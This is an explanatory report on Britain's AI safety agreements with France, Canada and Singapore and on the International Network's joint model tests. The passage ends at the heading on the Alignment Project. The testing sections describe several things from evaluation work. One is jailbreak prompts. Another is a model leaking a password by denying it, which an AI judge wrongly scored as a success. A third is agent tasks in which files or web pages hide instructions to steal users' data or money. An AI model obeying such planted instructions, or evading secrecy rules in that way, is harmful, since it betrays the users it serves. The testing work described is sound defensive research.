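# The UK's bilateral AI safety partnerships beyond the United States

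## The UK institute, its foreign counterparts and the kinds of agreement they sign

Since 2024 the United Kingdom has signed agreements with other governments on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is with the United States. The other partners include France, Canada, Singapore, Australia, Japan, Germany and Norway. Most of the agreements cover research on AI risks, methods for testing AI models and information sharing between officials.

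Two British bodies are responsible for most of these agreements. Rishi Sunak's government created the first, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in February 2023 to bring research funding, digital infrastructure and AI policy under one minister. AI safety was a small part of its work. According to its 2025–26 annual report, it was also responsible for £58.5 billion of public research money over four years, online safety, broadband and the government's own digital services (DSIT, 2026). In July 2026 the government shared out the department's functions, and its AI institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government.

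That institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available, and researches their risks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even these executives. In November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the institute under its original name, the AI Safety Institute. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, recall that world leaders at the summit concluded that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

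The name lasted until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, changed "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is doubtful that this changed much in practice, since Kyle himself said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Even so, foreign governments concerned mainly with discriminatory algorithms could now expect to need a different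 partner.

### What AISI can offer a partner, and what it lacks

Developers let AISI test models before release, and few other governments have similar access. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The New York Times, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By then AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, DSIT reported. Some of these agreements are based on wider deals. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, all with commitments to work with AISI.

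A partner does not automatically get this access. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a foreign institute will probably find it easier to get methods, advice and some findings than access to the models.

Other institutes can easily adopt AISI's methods. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Beaumont, AISI's interim director, also lists InspectCyber, for tests of hacking ability, and ControlArena, for experiments on controlling an untrustworthy AI system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use Inspect. But because anyone can download it, a partner's use of Inspect is weak evidence that an agreement with the UK achieved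 anything.

AISI also has resources that are harder to copy. The AI Security Institute reports priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, assuming this would maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, added £120 million, equal to two years of that planned budget. The institute's US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

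Staff figures vary a little. DSIT's annual report gives more than 100 technical staff, and the AI minister spoke of over a hundred technical experts in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The New York Times reported in May that there were roughly 100 employees in total, which looks too low because the official count excludes the policy and operations teams.

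AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of the developers, most of them American, and, as became clear in autumn 2026, of the US government. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had reversed course by 11 October, according to the Telegraph's report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and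 Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Though short, it showed that anything a third country hopes to learn from AISI about unreleased models depends on permission that Washington can in practice withdraw.

Parliament could change this, but British politicians disagree about whether it should. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in UK policy. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models,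 according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

### The counterparts in Japan, Singapore, Canada and France

Many governments have since set up their own institutes, often with British help. These share AISI's purpose but differ considerably in structure.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It mainly brings ministries and public research bodies together and publishes guides on how to evaluate AI systems and probe them for weaknesses.

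In May 2024 an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, became the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Its researchers design and run tests themselves, which makes it the most similar of the four to AISI in the kind of work it does, though not in size.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute was set up in November 2024 within the federal innovation ministry, with a starting budget of C$50 million over five years. Much of its research happens outside the institute. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council, the federal government's laboratory organisation, works on questions that the government sets.

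France followed in January 2025 with INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA brings together existing public bodies and has no legal existence of its own. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it, and its members do the technical work. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data specialists that supports regulators.

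All this limits the kinds of joint project AISI can run. AISI and the Singaporean institute can each run the same test on the same model and compare results. With Canada, pooling grant money for outside researchers is at least as natural as joint testing, because both sides already fund such researchers. For a project with France, AISI has to find the INESIA member with the right skills. A project with Japan is more likely to produce common guidance than a shared experiment. None of the four partners received Mythos, so a joint test with any of them is more likely to use a model that anyone can obtain.

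Australia, another of the UK's partners, opened its own centre later, in 2026. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had travelled there the year before to meet government leaders.

### The International Network

Most of these institutes also meet in a larger group, which began with a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. On 21 May 2024, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The statement covers sharing information about models, creating evaluations together "where appropriate", and a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The network started work that November.

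The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not members in their own right. Kenya is a member but did not sign, and Norway neither signed nor joined. A bilateral agreement with the UK therefore offers Germany and Norway a direct link to AISI that they lack through the network.

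In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and announces that the UK will coordinate the network. The British institute and its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already dropped "safety" from their names. The US center, part of the standards agency NIST, hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the network's new name.

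The network has so far produced mostly guidance, along with some joint tests. In 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, written for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document. Its advice to evaluators is to decide what an evaluation is for before choosing a benchmark, keep the settings and scoring rules comparable, work systematically to draw out a model's full ability, and keep proper logs. Individual members also wrote papers on open questions. The Singaporean institute discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help an attacker. INESIA advised evaluators short of time and computing power to begin with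 light tests and go deeper only where these find something.

This sort of work is easy to credit to the wrong agreement. If the UK and Singapore both take part in an exercise with eight other members, their participation is not evidence that their bilateral memorandum produced anything, unless a document links the exercise to the memorandum.

### How to read an agreement

The bilateral texts take several forms. A memorandum of understanding, or of cooperation, is a signed document on a single subject that usually sets out which bodies will work together and on what. A joint ministerial statement can be equally formal but tends to cover more subjects. In the one with Norway, cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes is one of six items. Sometimes AI safety gets only a paragraph, between trade and defence, in a declaration by two heads of government. A prime minister's name gives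 that paragraph political weight, but there is little room in it for detail.

None of these forms of agreement is normally legally binding. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", so neither country could sue the other for failing to act. It also makes all cooperation subject to each side's laws, policies and available resources. The statement avoids treaty language too. It sets out what "participants" intend to do, whereas treaties, by British convention, set out what "parties" "shall" do.

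The memorandum that the UK and US signed on 1 April 2024 is a useful benchmark for all these agreements. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its plans for a shared approach to evaluations, at least one joint test, technical research, information sharing and possible staff exchanges. Both governments also undertook to seek similar collaborations with other countries.

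The same summary uses the three verbs that express most of the commitments in these texts. "Will" indicates a settled course, as in "the partners will continue to identify and develop new opportunities for collaboration". "Intend to" indicates a plan that either side may drop, as in the statement that the institutes intend to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". "Explore" commits the partners only to looking into something, in this case "personnel exchanges", and a single meeting would be enough to meet that commitment.

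However, the strength of the verb is a poor guide to the strength of the pledge. The "will" in that example applies to something nobody could check, while the weaker "intend to" applies to a test that either took place or did not. The Norwegian ministers "committed to explore collaboration", a firm verb followed by a loose one. A better guide is whether a text names the bodies that have to act and sets a number, a date or a sum of money for what they must do. The Norwegian statement names AISI and its partner, AI Norway, but sets no number of tests, deadline or budget for their work together.

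## The first agreements, with France, Canada and Singapore, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 the UK agreed AI safety partnerships with France, Canada and Singapore. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, agreed the partnership with France and then the one with Canada. Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, signed the one with Singapore after the change of government that July, and in 2025 he oversaw a new commitment with France.

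### France: the partnership with Inria

AISI's first French partner was the research institute Inria. Donelan and the French research minister, Sylvie Retailleau, announced the partnership in London on 29 February 2024, eleven months before INESIA opened. It aimed to "jointly support the safe and responsible development of AI technology", according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024). The ministers named no project, test or staff exchange, and UK AISI's one-sentence *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* adds no detail.

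The ministers also announced £800,000 of new joint funding that day to help British and French researchers bid together for grants from programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, which the UK had recently rejoined as an associate. The government cited earlier work on HIV vaccines as an example of what such grants can achieve. It set aside none of the £800,000 for the partnership between AISI and Inria.

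A Franco-British committee on science and technology first met on the same day, with AI among its subjects. It meets only every two years, too rarely to steer research on models that developers replace every few months.

The British announcement also mentioned "similar partnerships" that the UK had already agreed with the US institute and the government of Singapore. But both memoranda came later, the US one on 1 April 2024 and the Singaporean one that November. British ministers evidently used "partnership" for working contacts as well as signed texts, so the word alone does not show that AISI and Inria signed anything.

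### Canada: from computing power to safety

Cooperation with Canada began with computing power. On 31 January 2024, in Ottawa, Donelan and Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, signed a memorandum on "compute", meaning the processing power, memory, storage and networking needed for large AI systems. The text, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), covers four subjects:

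- secure and affordable access to computing for researchers and companies
- the environmental impact of computing infrastructure
- joint AI research in fields such as climate and biomedicine
- training for AI specialists.

Nearly all the commitments are to explore, examine or share information. The two departments left money and timing to later talks and stated that the memorandum "holds no financial obligations" and is not legally binding.

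AI safety was not one of the four subjects. However, the UK government's press release, *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties*, mentions a plan to explore a "new shared resource" for joint AI research, an idea that reappeared in the safety partnership. On the same day, the ministers renewed a broader science partnership from 2017, whose priority technologies include AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

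Donelan had announced a small AI safety exchange scheme just before she arrived in Canada. It offered 35 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers a stay of 12 to 24 weeks in the other country. Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit organisation that funds research placements, ran it with the UK's Science and Innovation Network. Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program* lists a stipend of C$6,000 plus travel costs and an application deadline of 26 March 2024. The scheme was more specific than anything in the safety partnership that followed, but it was for university researchers and did not bring the two governments' own specialists together.

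Donelan and Champagne announced the safety partnership on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* sets out the partnership in under 500 words but contains more separate pledges than the French announcement or the later Singaporean one.

In the first group of pledges, the UK and Canada agreed to create "pathways" for sharing expertise on testing, choose further research priorities together, and enable professional exchanges and secondments (fixed-term loans of staff). They did not say how many people would move, for how long, or in which direction. Secondments would probably have helped Canada more, because AISI had already been testing models for some months while Canada was still planning its institute.

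In the most concrete pledge, AISI promised to give the Canadian institute a share of its priority access to the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded supercomputing capacity for AI research. This was the main way the May partnership built on the January memorandum, in which the two countries had agreed only to explore ways of sharing computing power. The ministers did not cite the memorandum. They presented the partnership as a continuation of the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had signed at the 2023 summit.

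The offer applied only to the institutes' joint research, so they could not use it until they had a joint project that needed a supercomputer. AISI did not specify how many hours of computing it would provide or when they would start. Canada agreed in general terms to share its own computing resources but did not name a machine.

A third pledge concerned systemic AI safety, which means protecting the social systems, such as health care and finance, in which AI is being deployed. A model that passes every laboratory test can still harm these systems, for example if many banks rely on it and it makes the same mistake in all of them at once. The British and Canadian institutes "intend to collaborate" with the US institute on a research programme to start this new field. This pledge was weaker than the one on computing because its verb was looser and it depended on a third government. Yet the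 UK government's notice, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), lists "a joint programme of research" among its three headline items and omits the US institute. The UK did start a systemic safety programme with £8.5 million of its own. Champagne gave a supportive quotation for the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, which shows political interest but is not evidence of a joint programme.

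Both governments also promised to exchange information regularly on standards for advanced AI and to work with standards bodies. They expected their institutes to contribute jointly to future international reports on AI risk. The AI Security Institute noted that month that the UK was already coordinating 30 countries on the first of these reports, so it would be difficult to credit such a contribution to the partnership.

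Much of this had to wait because the Canadian AI Safety Institute did not open until November 2024. For six months, AISI had no Canadian counterpart with which to exchange staff or share computing time. The ministers acknowledged that they would have to settle the details later, partly by "working toward a Memorandum of Understanding" on AI safety.

### The promised memorandum with Canada

The UK and Canada probably never signed the promised memorandum, though the evidence is indirect. The nearest thing to it dates from June 2025, when Mark Carney and Keir Starmer met. Carney's office reported that the two prime ministers had emphasised cooperation on AI for national security, including "a partnership agreement" to strengthen the two institutes' existing work. This could be the memorandum under another name, a paragraph in a broader deal, or a document that officials had yet to write. Neither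 government appears to have published a separate text.

In Montréal that December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and the UK's minister for digital government, Ian Murray, signed a memorandum on cooperation in digital government and the digital economy. AI safety was also on the agenda for their meeting, but the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) says only that the two institutes would "continue to collaborate". It would probably have mentioned a safety memorandum if one had existed by then.

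Cooperation on computing made more progress, but through other organisations. The UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* reports an agreement, also from Murray's visit, between the UK's National Supercomputing Centre and Canada's Digital Research Alliance. Neither is an AI safety body, so the agreement is closer to the January 2024 memorandum than to AISI's offer of priority access.

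The UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) names the May 2024 partnership and a 2025 Growth and Innovation Partnership as its basis, but does not name an AI safety memorandum. It also describes staff exchanges as something still to explore, which suggests that the 2024 secondments had not become routine.

The lack of a memorandum may not have done much harm, since a ministerial statement was evidently enough for the two institutes to work together. In 2025 the Canadian institute pledged C$1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

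### Singapore: a memorandum between working institutes

With Singapore the UK did sign a full memorandum. Kyle and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, signed it in London on 6 November 2024. Teo's ministry, known as MDDI, summarised it in a press release, and MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas of cooperation:

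- research on safer AI systems and on managing their risks
- international safety standards and protocols, possibly through the International Network
- more exchange of information between the two institutes
- joint development of frameworks for testing AI systems throughout their life cycle.

The fourth is the most substantial. A testing framework sets out what to test, at which stage and by what method, so two institutes that share one can compare their results. The life-cycle approach also extends testing past release, because a system can become less safe later, for instance when a company connects it to new tools or data. However, the ministry did not specify the number of frameworks, a deadline or a model for the institutes to test together.

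The memorandum also includes frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property rights, which the French and Canadian announcements do not address. An institute that tests unreleased models holds developers' secrets. It also has good reason to keep some of its test questions private, because a model trained on them would get misleadingly high scores. Institutes that write software together need to agree on who owns it. Without rules on these matters, officials can discuss methods in general but may have to withhold the useful details.

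The Singaporean bodies involved are the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and the Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Their British counterparts are DSIT and AISI. In each country, one body is responsible for policy and the other for technical work. All four had been in contact before the signing, and the ministry said the memorandum captured their "active exchanges" on research, standards and safety testing.

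The exchanges with Singapore had a longer diplomatic history than those with France or Canada. A digital trade agreement between the UK and Singapore took effect in 2022, and by the end of June 2023 the two governments had signed five memoranda under it. One, dated 27 June 2023, covered emerging technologies and included commitments to explore cooperation on AI. It predates the Bletchley summit and AISI, so it cannot have included any specific commitments on testing frontier models. But it gave officials a reason to start talking, which may be what the UK government had in mind when it claimed in February 2024 to have a partnership with Singapore already.

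The International Network started work in the same month, and both Teo and Kyle praised it in their statements on the memorandum. The two institutes could therefore work on all four areas through the network as well.

### The Paris summit

By early 2025 France had its own institute and was preparing to host the next summit in the series the UK had begun at Bletchley. The UK government still called the event an AI Safety Summit when it announced the Inria partnership. France renamed it the AI Action Summit, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. India co-hosted the summit. Sixty countries, including China, signed its declaration on 11 February 2025, but the UK and the US declined.

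The declaration covered much more than the dangers of advanced models. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* lists commitments to make AI more accessible and "sustainable for people and the planet", and to keep its development transparent, safe and trustworthy. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, defended regulation as necessary for progress in AI, while the British government talked about balancing opportunity and security.

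Downing Street said the UK did not sign the declaration because it did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal adequately with "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated both reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that the UK had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

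The complaint about clarity is hard to accept, because the UK had signed other texts with few practical details, including its compute memorandum with Canada. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to identify what the government disagreed with in the declaration. The security objection is more plausible, because three days later Kyle renamed AISI and described its work in terms of national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* also interprets the refusal favourably, as a possible sign that the UK was willing to defend the Bletchley summit's focus on serious risks.

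Many people suspected that the UK was following Washington. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. A Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US," and no public evidence contradicts him. Still, AISI's work depends largely on American developers, so the government had an interest in staying close to the US. The British trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision partly for that reason.

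The disagreement does not seem to have damaged relations between the two institutes. It concerned a declaration by heads of government, which AISI and INESIA did not need in order to work together. Five months later the British government announced that the institutes had agreed to hold "further" technical workshops, which implies that they had already held some. But it did not say when those took place or what they covered, so they may have come before the Paris summit.

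### The link between AISI and INESIA, July 2025

The announcement about workshops came on 10 July 2025, during Macron's state visit to the UK. The British press release, which Total Telecom reprinted, was mainly about protecting power grids, transport and banking from jamming of satellite navigation signals. The release said in one sentence that AISI and INESIA would hold more workshops as part of closer joint work on frontier AI, and gave national security as the reason. The summary in MLex's *UK, France announce AI supercomputer partnership, infrastructure shield* (2025) likewise mentions only workshops.

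The French account makes the partnership sound more formal. DG Trésor (2025), the treasury department of the French economy ministry, listed the partnership between AISI and INESIA among several that the two countries had made official at the summit. Two others were between the governments' digital services and between the supercomputing centres GENCI and Bristol. The UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration* mentions neither safety institute. Its passage on economic growth includes a general promise to "lead Europe on safely harnessing AI". The two governments may well have recognised a formal link between the institutes, but the only activity they announced under it was the workshops.

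Inria, AISI's original partner, separately agreed at the summit to set up a joint AI research centre with University College London, one of three university agreements that DG Trésor listed. The government link with AISI now ran through INESIA, which the French prime minister's security secretariat helps to steer. Inria remained connected to AISI as a member of INESIA.

This fitted a wider change of purpose. In February 2024 the French partnership was meant to support "safe and responsible" AI, and the Canadian statement that May used much the same language. By the summer of 2025 the British government was justifying the workshops with France on national security grounds, and Carney's office described cooperation with AISI in similar terms. The French treasury did not give this reason in its account. UKTN's *UK and France sign supercomputing partnership* (2025) described the July agreements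 as a sign that the two countries had put aside their differences over Paris, at least for the time being. The emphasis on security probably helped on the British side, because the UK had found the Paris declaration too weak on that subject.

### How specific the pledges were

All these texts name the bodies that are supposed to cooperate, but none sets a numerical target, a date or a funding amount for their work on AI safety.

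| Agreement | Main bodies | Most specific pledge | Details left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, February 2024 | AISI, Inria | To advance AI safety research together | Everything else |
| Canada, May 2024 | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute | AISI shares its priority access to the AI Research Resource | Computing hours, start date |
| Singapore, November 2024 | AISI, DSIT, Infocomm Media Development Authority, Digital Trust Centre | Joint development of testing frameworks | Number, deadline, models to test |
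| France, July 2025 | AISI, INESIA | Further technical workshops | Number, dates, subjects |

The Canadian partnership is the most specific, because AISI promised a particular resource to a particular institute. But it is not the easiest to check, since supercomputing centres do not necessarily publish who has used whose allocation, and secondments can happen without public notice. Singapore's pledge is looser, but the institutes would have good reason to publish a joint testing framework, if only so that others could use it. The French workshops would be easy to verify if either institute released an agenda or a list of participants, but neither had promised to do so.

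None of the three partnerships includes a plan like the one in the US memorandum for a joint test on a publicly accessible model. A similar line would have been easy to add to the Canadian or Singaporean text, since such a test needs no secret access or new money.

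## The joint research, funding and testing that followed

The UK had promised a joint test only to the United States, but it ran three with other partners through the International Network between November 2024 and July 2025. AISI also set up its own research funds, and Canada contributed to the largest.

### The first joint test, November 2024

The British, American and Singaporean institutes led a trial test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, for the network's opening meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, used in the test. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes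 something up. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy for a leading model, but they mainly wanted to find out whether different teams would get the same results from the same model.

At first, the three teams' scores on the maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read through the model's answers together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on answer length, which can cut off a long chain of reasoning before the model reaches its conclusion. The other was the rule a program uses to pick the final answer out of the text, because a poor rule can miss a correct answer.

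After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the mistakes in Singapore's first run came from the test, not the model.

Debugging could not close the gap in scores on the reading benchmark, because the teams had prompted the model differently. The American institute spent extra time on detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got a score of 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 using basic instructions with four examples, and the UK got 73.3 using basic instructions with no examples. Two governments could therefore publish scores more than nine points apart for the same model without either having made an error.

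Only the American institute ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples it was given were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

The exercise was a network project, although it resembled the test on a public model that the UK and US had planned in their memorandum. It cannot have resulted from the UK's memorandum with Singapore, because testing began in October and the ministers did not sign it until 6 November.

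### The multilingual test, February 2025

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third model and human annotators both judged the answers.

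Human markers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally slightly worse than those in English. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, however, the English answers were about 8 points worse than those in the best other language for one model, and 14 points worse for the other.

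The AI judge was not reliable enough to replace people. It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then helped with the harmful request. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It declined to reveal the password but said the password was not "Delta012", and the judge counted this as a success.

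Canadian staff, who handled Cantonese and Farsi, found that a correct translation can still make a bad test. One prompt about misusing copyrighted poetry involved T. S. Eliot, whose work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt did not test copyright misuse there. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the others in Mandarin. In Farsi, the models tended to give an explanation before refusing, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of an answer.

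Small differences between languages mean little, because the results came from a single run and most languages had few annotators. The UK's share of the work is also unclear. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), published during the Paris summit, lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors, but Vij and colleagues say Singapore led.

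### The test of AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the results to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States was not among the nine members that took part, although the testers used its version of a hacking benchmark.

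Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks the user openly asked for something criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data or money.

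One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, much lower than the rates for chatbots in the previous exercise. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that agents are that much more dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or mishandling its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. The AI judges also did worse. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

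Translating software was harder than translating questions. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working and the agent would look less capable than it was. The instructions also asked the judge to work out whether each request was malicious. French staff saw this as a problem because the testers already knew the answer, and wrote a version without that question.

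The UK led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. British, Australian and EU staff gave two open models the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. In each task, an agent must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text. The staff allowed ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. In the runs used to compare instructions, the better model, Model E, solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only a tenth of those in Cybench.

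Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference. The model often repeated itself, making exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29% of its runs.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's was largely unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, attributes the fall to Model F, probably by mistake, since the detailed figures show it for Model E.

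Faults in the test again caused some failures. The instructions for one task referred the agents to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. Signs of missing files, broken connections or similar faults appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, so the comparison may be unfair to Model F.

| Country | November 2024 | Multilingual test | Test of agents |
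|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Co-led; ran the maths and reading benchmarks | Lead author of the first summary, with Singapore and Japan | Led and ran the hacking tests, with Australia and the EU |
| Singapore | Co-led; ran the maths and reading benchmarks | Led; ran the tests in all ten languages; wrote the marking guide | Led and ran the fraud and leakage tests |
| Japan | No separate role reported | Repeated the Japanese tests independently | Checked Singapore's English marking; translated and marked the Japanese tasks |
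| Canada | No separate role reported | Translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and marked tasks; helped analyse the hacking results |
| France | No separate role reported | Marked and analysed the French answers | Supplied 13 fraud tasks; tried another model and new instructions for the judge |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the UK and Singapore published the agent results together. This is the closest thing to the joint testing frameworks that the two countries promised in their memorandum. Their agreement may have made the work easier, but the institutes present all three exercises as the network's. The network does not appear to have completed a fourth by late 2026.

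### Grants for systemic safety

The UK and Canada had also hoped to start a programme on systemic AI safety with the United States, but it became a British programme with some foreign participants. Applicants had to be based in the UK, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, though the government encouraged them to work with researchers abroad.

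In the first half of 2025, AISI chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists grants of up to £200,000 each, so the first awards used at most £4 million of the £8.5 million. The government had said the most promising projects could receive more money later.

One of the 20 brings together the University of Oxford, McGill University and Mila, a research institute in Montréal, to study AI agents and the truthfulness of information. Another includes a researcher at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, organised the review of applications, and AISI made the final choice. The scheme was AISI's own, and the Canadian link was between universities.

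AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Universities and non-profit organisations abroad can apply directly for £50,000 to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. A French or Canadian university could therefore win a grant without any agreement between governments.

### The Alignment Project

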